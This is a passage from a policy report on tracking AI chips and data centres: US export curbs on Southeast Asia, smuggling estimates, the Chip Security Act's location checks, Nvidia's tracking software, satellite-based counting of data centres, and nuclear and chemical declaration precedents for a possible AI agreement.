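Delays may hurt data-centre operators more than the paperwork. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects new projects to slip by months. He told CNA, in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, that lenders would withhold funding if an operator could not say when its chips would arrive. The licence requirement also affects buyers with no connection to China, such as telephone companies, research institutes and governments that want their own AI systems.

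The cost of checking a customer is easier to defend. Renting 758 H100s for a year would cost about $13 million to $20 million at $2 to $3 per chip-hour, and a cloud company normally investigates a customer anyway when a contract is that large. Operators can answer that they must also check many smaller customers to find out which ones share an owner. Software could do much of that work if ownership records are accurate.

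Operators in the five countries have a stronger complaint about competition. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to buy chips for its own data centre, while an American rival in Malaysia can buy them without one if its supplier files reports. BIS could reply that American companies are easier to hold to account, and that they too need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. But that would not help a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers. BIS could treat such companies more fairly by offering them the same exemption in return for the same monthly reports, from which it would also learn about more chips.

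Governments in the region have mostly promised to cooperate. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* quotes Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, as saying "we will comply", though officials were still negotiating with Washington. The bank CIMB estimated that, in its worst case, the restrictions could cut Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumed that data centres suffered six months of disruption and developers postponed a quarter of the capacity under construction.

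Singapore objected more to the suggestion that it was a weak link. In *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026), a government spokesperson said that the country did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong added that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Figures for 2025 in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* support him: Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there.

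The Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. These threats may produce compliance while everyone needs American chips, but they are a poor basis for an agreement that would require the United States to open its own data centres to inspection. Wong said that his government knows exactly how the advanced chips in Singapore's data centres are deployed and can help American officials check, which is closer to what such an agreement would need. If that is true, Singapore knows more about the chips on its territory than the United States has required anyone to report about chips on its own.

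## Tracking AI chips after they are sold

BIS now receives monthly reports on AI chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The reports show where each shipment went, but not where the chips are a year later. Congress, Nvidia and several governments are working on ways to track chips for longer, mainly because smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands to China in violation of American export controls.

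### What a sale shows

Nvidia can identify each data-centre chip by its serial number and knows which company it shipped the chip to. That company is often a server builder, such as Dell or Supermicro, which sells the finished server to a distributor or a cloud company. If the export needs a licence, the applicant also tells BIS who the parties are, how many chips the buyer wants and what the buyer plans to do with them.

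A licence shows that BIS has allowed a sale, but not whether the chips have shipped. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None of them had shipped by then, so an estimate of China's holdings based on the licences would have been too high by nearly 880,000 chips.

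After delivery, the records go out of date as owners resell chips or move them to other buildings. If 10 per cent of chips changed owner or site each year and nobody updated the record, only about 66 per cent of the entries would still be right after four years. (The 10 per cent is only an illustration.)

The gap can be large for a single customer. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's machines, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other 50,000 or so would equal about 111,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under a month. The allegation that they went to China is unproven, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department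 added Megaspeed to its Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology.

### How many chips reached China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. The estimate has a very wide range because it extrapolates from a few known cases. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the estimate to the end of 2025, and Epoch made its own in April 2026.

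| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Quantities of different chips can be compared in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The ChinaTalk and Epoch figures are not independent of the CNAS figure, because ChinaTalk started from that figure and Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's method.

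Epoch estimated the total in two ways. For the first estimate, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each seller handled, and added an allowance for chips that bypassed those sellers. This gave about 700,000. Epoch gave the first estimate more weight, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the second because very large values in both simulations pull the average up.

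Much of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch's central guess was 25 per cent, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. If investigators had confirmed the smuggling of 130,000 H100-equivalents, the true total would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 520,000 at 25 per cent and 1.3 million at 10 per cent.

Trade statistics offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference of about $3.2 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' trade figures often differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling and not every server contains AI chips.

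Epoch's median estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and about 3 per cent of the world's. Divided into clusters of 8,000 H100s, it would be enough for about 80 developers to each complete a 10^26 FLOP training run within a year. The width of the range may matter more for an agreement, because if China left half a million AI chips out of a declaration, American officials could not tell from these estimates that it was incomplete.

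### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require exporters to check that their chips stay where they should. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 (The Lobby, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The most detailed later text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered in June 2026.

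The June text covers AI chips, and computers containing them, that fall into certain export-control categories and that their makers design or market for data centres. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that a company exports or transfers abroad. The mechanism must allow someone to verify whether the product has gone illegally to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. It can take several forms:

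- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements, from an American company that controls the chips or another organisation the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all of them
- location checks that measure how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server
- any other method that the Secretary finds good enough

The Secretary decides which of these to require and can set different rules for different regions and companies. For example, a large American cloud company might only have to sign a statement about its Malaysian data centre, while a little-known Malaysian company might have to install tracking software.

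In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger who supports a pause in AI development, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced. She contrasts them with nuclear inspections, where inspectors can arrive at random or at short notice so that nobody has time to move anything. This is a good objection to audits, though the Secretary could answer it by specifying short-notice visits in the regulations.

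Rehman also criticizes the deadlines. If the Act became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be required until December 2027. The Secretary would then have until December 2028 to assess stronger ones, and up to two more years to require them.

Exporters might have to report very little. The version that the committee approved in March 2026 required a rule making companies tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to rule out that a chip had been diverted, or when they found signs of tampering. In the June text, the rule only "may include" such a duty. Neither version would require companies to report on other chips. The June text also allows, but does not require, the Secretary to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered product abroad, and to demand the information needed for it from anyone in the supply chain. For a government that wants to know who can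 train large models, this optional record is the most valuable part of the Act.

The Act was not yet law in early December. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had just given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had made only minimal changes to it and two related chip bills. Congress had not released the final text, so it was unclear whether reporting would be compulsory.

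### Measuring distance by signal delay

A location check starts with a landmark server, a computer whose own position the verifier knows. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, and the signal has to go there and back:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

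If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the server. Slow network equipment and indirect cables can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away. Radio signals travel about 50 per cent faster than light in fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow for 1,500 km.

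The check is more useful the farther the data centre is from a forbidden country. Hainan, the nearest large part of China to Kuala Lumpur, is about 1,900 km away, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is not in China by either calculation. But Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. Light in fibre covers that distance and back in 1.5 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could easily add more than that. The check might therefore fail to show that a chip in Hanoi was outside China, even if its owner had never moved it.

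CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, gives an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km). To prove that a chip is within that distance, a landmark server would need to receive a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, so it would have to be very close to the data centre. A verifier could also compare the delays from several distant servers with typical delays, but this would only estimate the chip's location, not prove it.

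Even a perfect result shows only that something holding the chip's secret key was within the circle at the time of the check. It does not identify who is renting the chip or what the chip is computing. A chip that does not reply may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or in a secure building with no internet connection. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips were out of service on an average day, someone would have to account for 1,000 chips that did not reply.

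In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the Act, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him during technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). CAIS Action Fund says that developers already have working prototypes on H100s. These prototypes suggest that the check is feasible, but they do not show how often it would fail across thousands of data centres, so it is still untested at that scale.

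### Nvidia's own tracking software

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive faced a Senate hearing on export controls. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and that Nvidia presented the requirement as a way to combat smuggling.

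The software was already available to data centres for monitoring their machines. A small program on each server collects readings and sends them to an online service run by Nvidia. Chips from the two newest generations can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) does not list this feature for the H100's generation. The software therefore provides weaker evidence about many of the chips Nvidia has already sold.

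It is unclear exactly how Nvidia will locate a chip. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system uses server readings and communication delays. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will check locations during government audits, or when the requirement will begin. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse to cooperate.

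Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. If all were B200s, each worth about 2.3 H100s, they would make up about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch's figures. The new requirement will raise that share, but it does not apply to American data centres or to foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. It also leaves the tracking to a company that earns money from every chip it sells. BIS can request the results, but a regulator that relied on them would want its own landmark servers and the right to choose which sites to inspect.

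### A register run by the Commerce Department

Location checks would be more useful with a full list of the chips that should respond. Before the 2024 election, Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposed that BIS keep such a list for high-end AI chips. Manufacturers would register each chip when they made it, and owners would report every later transfer.

The first step is easy because few companies are involved. Nvidia and AMD sold more than 95 per cent of high-end AI chips when Convergence Analysis wrote its report. Most other designers rent out access to their chips instead of selling them, as Google has done with its own processors. A register that starts at the first sale would miss those chips, so the duty to register chips would have to begin at manufacture, regardless of who keeps them.

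Requiring companies to report transfers is harder. American law already makes companies report some transfers of defence equipment, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring reports of sales between foreign companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to extend the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. It could then deny future supplies to anyone who failed to report. Convergence Analysis expected American allies to object to being monitored.

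The group also considered adding security features to the chips. It thought these would be hard to build and owners could probably bypass them, so it did not expect the government to require them soon. Congress has since come close to requiring location checks, although the June text of the Chip Security Act does not require physical changes to chips.

CNAS has suggested a smaller version, in which companies would notify BIS when they export controlled chips, re-export them or transfer ownership. It believes BIS could require this under its existing powers. Funding may be a greater obstacle, because BIS had a budget of only $191 million in 2025 for all its work. If an official took ten minutes to process each transfer, a million transfers would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for about 90 people. Software could handle most of the routine reports, leaving staff to investigate discrepancies.

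### The withdrawn export draft and Malaysia's plan

Early in 2026 the Commerce Department considered going further, and circulated a draft rule within the government that would have required licences to export AI chips to almost any country. According to press reports in March, buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips would have faced a fairly simple review. Companies planning larger clusters would have needed advance clearance, and might have had to accept visits by American officials. If one company was to have more than 200,000 chips in one country, that country's government would have had to make security commitments and invest in American AI. The department withdrew the draft in mid-March.

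Those tiers would have suited a monitoring system well. Even if each new chip counted as 3.4 H100s, a cluster of 1,000 new chips would need more than two years to complete a 10^26-operation training run, so officials could have left small buyers alone and visited the larger sites. The demand for investment was unrelated to monitoring and would have made the scheme look like a way to extract money from allies.

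Malaysia plans to collect some of the same information by making data centres disclose the chips they import and the electricity they use. Since July 2025, its trade ministry has also required 30 days' notice before anyone exports American AI chips from the country or ships them through it.

An official could look for missing chips by comparing an operator's imports with its electricity use. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 of the chips need about 12.5 megawatts before cooling. If an operator had imported 10,000 but used only 4 megawatts, most of its chips would be idle or somewhere else, and an inspector would have a reason to visit. The check would be weaker in a building that also housed ordinary servers, because their electricity use could hide the fact that chips were missing. A government that collects these figures also learns about chips that American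 law does not track, such as those from Huawei.

### Objections from chip makers and from China

Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund replies that checking signal delay needs neither, because the software would only answer the server and could not read the customer's data or stop the chip. It also claims that the Act forbids such mechanisms, but the June text states only that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, which is weaker than a ban.

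Any program that sends information out of a data centre gives attackers one more thing to exploit. But data centres already run software that monitors their chips in far more detail than a tracking program would. Publishing the tracking program's code so that customers can inspect it would partly address the concern.

The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that China's cybersecurity agency has asked Nvidia whether its products contain backdoors that could give the United States access, and that Nvidia has denied it. Chinese officials have an interest in steering buyers towards domestic chips, but their suspicion also has some basis. American politicians openly want location tracking to keep chips away from China, and a Chinese customer cannot be sure that a later software update will only report the chip's location.

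Chip makers also worry that foreign customers will buy from someone else. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Supporters of the Act reply that the government restricts exports to whole regions partly because it cannot tell which buyers will pass chips on, so better tracking would let it approve more sales. Under the June text, the Secretary would recommend where export controls could be looser for chips with security mechanisms, and could waive the requirements if foreign competition makes them too costly. But Malaysian companies would have good reason to doubt the promise of easier exports, since the November rule made them seek licences even if they had no Chinese customers. Nvidia has chosen to impose tracking on foreign neoclouds, which suggests that it does not expect to lose many of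 them as customers.

### Using the same tools in an agreement with China

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development would have to cover chips in both countries. The Chip Security Act's requirements apply only to chips abroad, so it would not help with those in the United States. The same check is technically possible in an American data centre, but Congress would have to pass a different law to require it.

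Smuggled chips are harder to deal with because their owners have strong reasons to hide them while the United States is trying to punish the trade. Yet a Chinese declaration that left them out could omit a third of the country's AI computing power. American officials would probably have to promise not to use the declaration to prosecute anyone or to cut off the companies named in it. Such an amnesty would be very unpopular in Congress, where members of both parties want tougher enforcement. Epoch notes that selling these chips is not illegal within China, so the Chinese government could ask for the information without accusing its own companies of a crime.

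The two governments would also have to agree on who does the measuring. With permission, China could place its own landmark servers near American data centres so that it would not have to trust Nvidia's timing. It would still have to trust the secret keys inside the chips. If Nvidia or the American government kept copies, a computer in Texas could respond in place of a chip that was somewhere else. The United States would have the same doubt about keys in Huawei's chips. Inspectors could reduce this doubt by visiting sites and comparing serial numbers with the register, at least for chips registered from the start.

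A location check would not have detected OpenAI's pause in September 2026, because the chips stayed where they were. But it could help show that nobody had moved chips from a declared site to a secret one.

A record of which chips exist and who received them would be the most reusable result of the campaign against smuggling. Officials could start it now for the United States' own purposes and share a version of it later. If they waited until an agreement was signed, ten years of sales would be hard to reconstruct. They would have to keep the record separate from criminal investigations, because owners who expected a penalty would stop updating their entries.

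## Counting chips and data centres from outside

The reporting schemes described so far depend on manufacturers, cloud companies or developers handing over their records. Epoch AI, the research group behind several of the estimates above, cannot demand records. It uses satellite photographs, public documents and financial reports to estimate the size of about a hundred data centres and who owns most of the world's AI chips. A well-funded government could presumably learn at least as much.

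### Finding a data centre

A search usually begins with a lead, such as a press release, a news report or a post on social media. In one example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers read that Amazon was building data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

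From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse, but cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help to tell them apart. Local permits provide details that a photograph cannot. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number of generators, the power of each and the name of the site's owner.

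Photographs can also show that a company's statement is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. In April 2025 the builder said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, although the company had been offered permits for only 15.

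Researchers already knew where both of these sites were. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone can reliably find even very large data centres from images alone, because the buildings may look too ordinary. Recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so a small research group cannot afford weekly images of a whole country.

### From cooling equipment to power

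Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough measure of the computing inside. Epoch has collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how their capacity varies with the number and size of their fans. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies.

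At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed almost exactly the same capacity. The method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

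Epoch reduces such errors by combining sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of the power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. It expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW.

### From power to chips at Colossus 2

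Colossus 2, also in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, the company formed when SpaceX bought xAI. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its IT power at 946 MW. To convert this into a number of chips, one first removes the share used by equipment outside the AI servers, for which Epoch allows 14 per cent on top of the servers' own power:

946 MW ÷ 1.14 ≈ 830 MW

The next step is to divide by the power each chip draws together with its share of the server. SpaceX's stock-market filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors that uses about 210 MW, or 1.91 kilowatts per processor. Assuming that this figure holds for the whole site:

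830,000 kW ÷ 1.91 kW ≈ 435,000 chips

Each of these chips can perform about 2.53 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the site has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. Epoch's figure is 1.112 million.

The two results agree so closely partly because Epoch also used the filing, which lists at least 440,000 chips in total. The cooling equipment provides a more independent test. Using a method that involves counting fans, Epoch calculated that the equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power, which by the same steps gives 390,000 chips, about 11 per cent fewer than the company listed. That is a good result for this kind of method, although the calculation still takes the type of chip and its power use from the filing.

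The result depends heavily on the type of chip. If the building held H100s, which need about 1.25 kilowatts each including their share of the server, 946 MW would support only about 660,000 of them. With the mix of Huawei chips that Epoch assumes at a site in northern China, the same power would support the equivalent of about 450,000 H100s. The roof hides the chips, so Epoch usually infers their type from what the owner was buying at the time.

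That inference can change sharply when assumptions about the chips change. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, on 6 November 2026 Epoch cut its estimate for Huawei's data centre in Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, because it now assumed that the chips there included many older or less powerful ones. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 MW to 197 MW.

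Estimates also go out of date quickly because companies keep building. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW in early November, behind an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses. A later edition of Epoch AI's directory ranks Colossus 2 first again, at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

### How much of the world Epoch can see

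Epoch began its satellite project in November 2025 with 13 American data centres. The project now covers 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database included 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The range is wide because Epoch has to estimate both the computing power at the sites it knows and the computing power of all the AI chips sold.

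Some of the missing computing power is in smaller data centres. Epoch generally includes a site only if it will have roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. It also concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later. Some large buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

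An older Epoch dataset relies mainly on company disclosures and media reports and includes many smaller machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, used it to analyse 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and 2025. To qualify, a system needed at least 1 per cent of the computing power of the largest one known at the time. The researchers estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total.

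About 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Companies owned about 80 per cent of it in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019, as the share owned by universities and government laboratories shrank. These figures cover the systems the researchers could find, so they may overstate the holdings of countries and companies that publicise their machines.

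Coverage of China is especially weak. American export controls give Chinese owners a reason not to disclose which chips they have, and far fewer Chinese planning documents are available online. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound, and left China out of a chart of planned clusters because there was too little information. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that uses Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 data centres in an earlier edition were Chinese.

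Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a large site in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023. A satellite image from June 2025 showed coloured blurs on some of the cooling fans. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, which blurs a turning fan in this way, so Epoch concluded that the first building was operating. By August 2026, Epoch estimated that the site had 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of its August estimate for Colossus 2.

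### Counting chips through company accounts

Epoch also estimates how many chips exist by using the revenue that chip companies publish every quarter and the prices that analysts and journalists report. For example, a hypothetical company that earned $30 billion from AI chips priced between $25,000 and $35,000 each must have sold between about 860,000 and 1.2 million. Epoch runs such calculations many times with different plausible values, then reports the median and a range that contains 90 per cent of the results.

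This doesn't work for Amazon's Trainium chips, because Amazon mostly keeps them and rents out their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* starts instead from an estimate that two data centres built for Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. Epoch thinks they may account for about half of all Trainium2 chips in use, which would make the total about 2.6 million. An error in the estimate for those two sites would therefore carry over into Epoch's count of the world's chips.

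Epoch AI uses sellers' statements to work out who owns the chips. Nvidia, for example, often discloses the share of its data-centre revenue that comes from hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest data centres. Analysts' estimates and reports of big purchases help to divide that share between them. Epoch's latest figures show that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government that required reports from these five American companies alone would learn about more than two-thirds of the total.

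Epoch AI separately used customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where the chips went. It found that 72 per cent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China. The American share is close to the 75 per cent in the supercomputer study, which is mildly reassuring because the two methods use different evidence.

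China's total computing power is uncertain, partly because Epoch's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and approaches it in two ways. One article counts the chips China could have obtained through every channel, and another infers the total from the computing power Chinese models would need.

A sold chip may also not be running yet. According to Epoch AI, the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, but only about 12 million if they take six. The computing power sold each quarter has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued steadily, about 60 per cent of all the AI computing power ever sold would be less than a year old, and a year-old inventory would miss it.

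### Who uses the machines

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it. In September 2026 Epoch began publishing separate estimates of chip use by five leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). These rely on what the developers disclose about their power capacity, on financial filings and on analysis of large data centres.

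OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only about 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so an observer who finds a large data centre cannot assume that a frontier developer is using it. Contracts between developers and cloud companies are often secret. Epoch had listed VNET, which operates a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, as the owner of the chips there. In October 2026 it changed the listed owner to ByteDance, which owns TikTok, but marked the new entry "speculative".

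Colossus 2 has at least three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes software for programmers. If Anthropic stopped training there and another user took over its chips, the cooling fans would keep running and satellite images would not show the change.

### What governments can add

States can watch each other with better tools than Epoch has. These include what arms-control specialists call national technical means, such as military satellites and the interception of communications. A government can also recruit informants, question companies under its jurisdiction and search their sales records for buyers with no obvious need for so many chips.

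Thermal images are a promising addition. The Federation of American Scientists suggests studying them for warmth from a data centre's roof, cooling units and substation. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat in patches as small as 3.5 metres across. Unlike an ordinary photograph, such an image might show whether a finished building is in use, although it could not distinguish training a model from answering customers' questions.

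Unusual electricity use could also reveal a site. A government can check domestic power companies' records, but abroad it would need informants or intercepted data. An owner can avoid the grid by generating electricity on site, as xAI has done with gas turbines, but the turbines are visible and give off heat. Many factories also use tens of megawatts around the clock, so high consumption justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that a site is a data centre.

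Governments do not publish how small a data centre they can find. The best public guide is commercial use of satellite images, which are most useful for data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller ones can fit inside existing industrial or office buildings. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, especially when they have a tip, but nobody outside them knows by how much.

A site below that size can still train a large model. The table gives the time needed to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed, using the computing power per megawatt that Epoch estimated for Colossus 2 and for Huawei's Horinger site:

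| IT power of site | With Colossus 2's chips | With Horinger's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | about 8 months | about 20 months |
| 50 MW | about 7 weeks | about 4 months |
| 100 MW | about 25 days | about 2 months |

With the newest American chips, a developer could complete such a training run within a year on about 7 MW of power. An inspector relying on satellites would have to distinguish the data centre from a very large number of ordinary industrial buildings. This will get harder because each generation of chips does more computing with the same power.

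### Testing a declaration without replacing it

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because they reveal little about the number and type of chips or how much power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that nobody can see the chips, but argues that images can verify construction and give broad estimates of capacity. Epoch's work since then supports both views. It has measured the electrical power of many large sites fairly well, but the Wuhu revision shows how much an estimate of computing power can depend on a guess about the hardware.

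Outside observation might be enough for a limit that covers only the very largest training runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would need about 320,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 270 MW with chips like those at Colossus 2. A site of that size would be hard to hide from a government looking for it, though a developer might divide the work between several smaller sites. Outside observation would not be enough for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a developer could finish a run of that size at a site too small for observers to find reliably.

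Counting from outside would also miss a modest understatement. Suppose the owner of 1.1 million H100-equivalents declared only 80 per cent of them. The undeclared 220,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days, but a gap of that size would be well within Epoch's usual margin of error. To find it, an inspector would have to enter the building and count the chips, and a treaty would have to allow this.

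Outside evidence is much better at catching large omissions. One photograph of an undeclared 100 MW data centre would be enough to challenge a state's declaration. Officials could also compare the total number of declared chips with estimates from sales and customs records. If a country had bought about two million H100-equivalents and declared one million, it would have to explain where the rest had gone. The comparison would work better for the United States, whose chip companies publish detailed accounts, than for China.

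But observers might see less under an agreement than they do now. Epoch's best figures for Colossus 2 came from a stock-market filing, and many of its other estimates depend on press releases and public permits. Companies publish this information because they want investors and need permission to build, and most have had little reason to hide their data centres. A state that intended to cheat could classify the permits, build inside an old factory and order its companies to stop talking to the press. Epoch's current coverage of 46 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how much of a hidden programme Epoch would find.

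## What nuclear and chemical declarations show about first inventories

Two arms-control treaties require states to list dangerous materials and let inspectors check the list. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from making nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all members. Once the inspection rules take effect for a country, it has only weeks to declare what it holds, but checking the declaration takes far longer. Inspectors needed about two years to check South Africa's nuclear declaration, and they are still not satisfied with Syria's chemical declaration after thirteen years.

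### Thirty days to declare

NPT members without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's standard text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), requires an initial report on all the nuclear material covered, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agency uses the report to set up an inventory and sends inspectors to check it. The state must then report changes every month, similar to how exporters now report shipments of AI chips to Malaysia.

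The report leaves out uranium in mines and ore mills, and a state can ask the agency to exempt small amounts of material, such as a kilogram of plutonium. A state may also withdraw material for a military use that the NPT does not forbid, such as submarine fuel. The agency then knows the total quantity but cannot inspect the material. A similar exception for military computing would leave a very large gap in an AI agreement.

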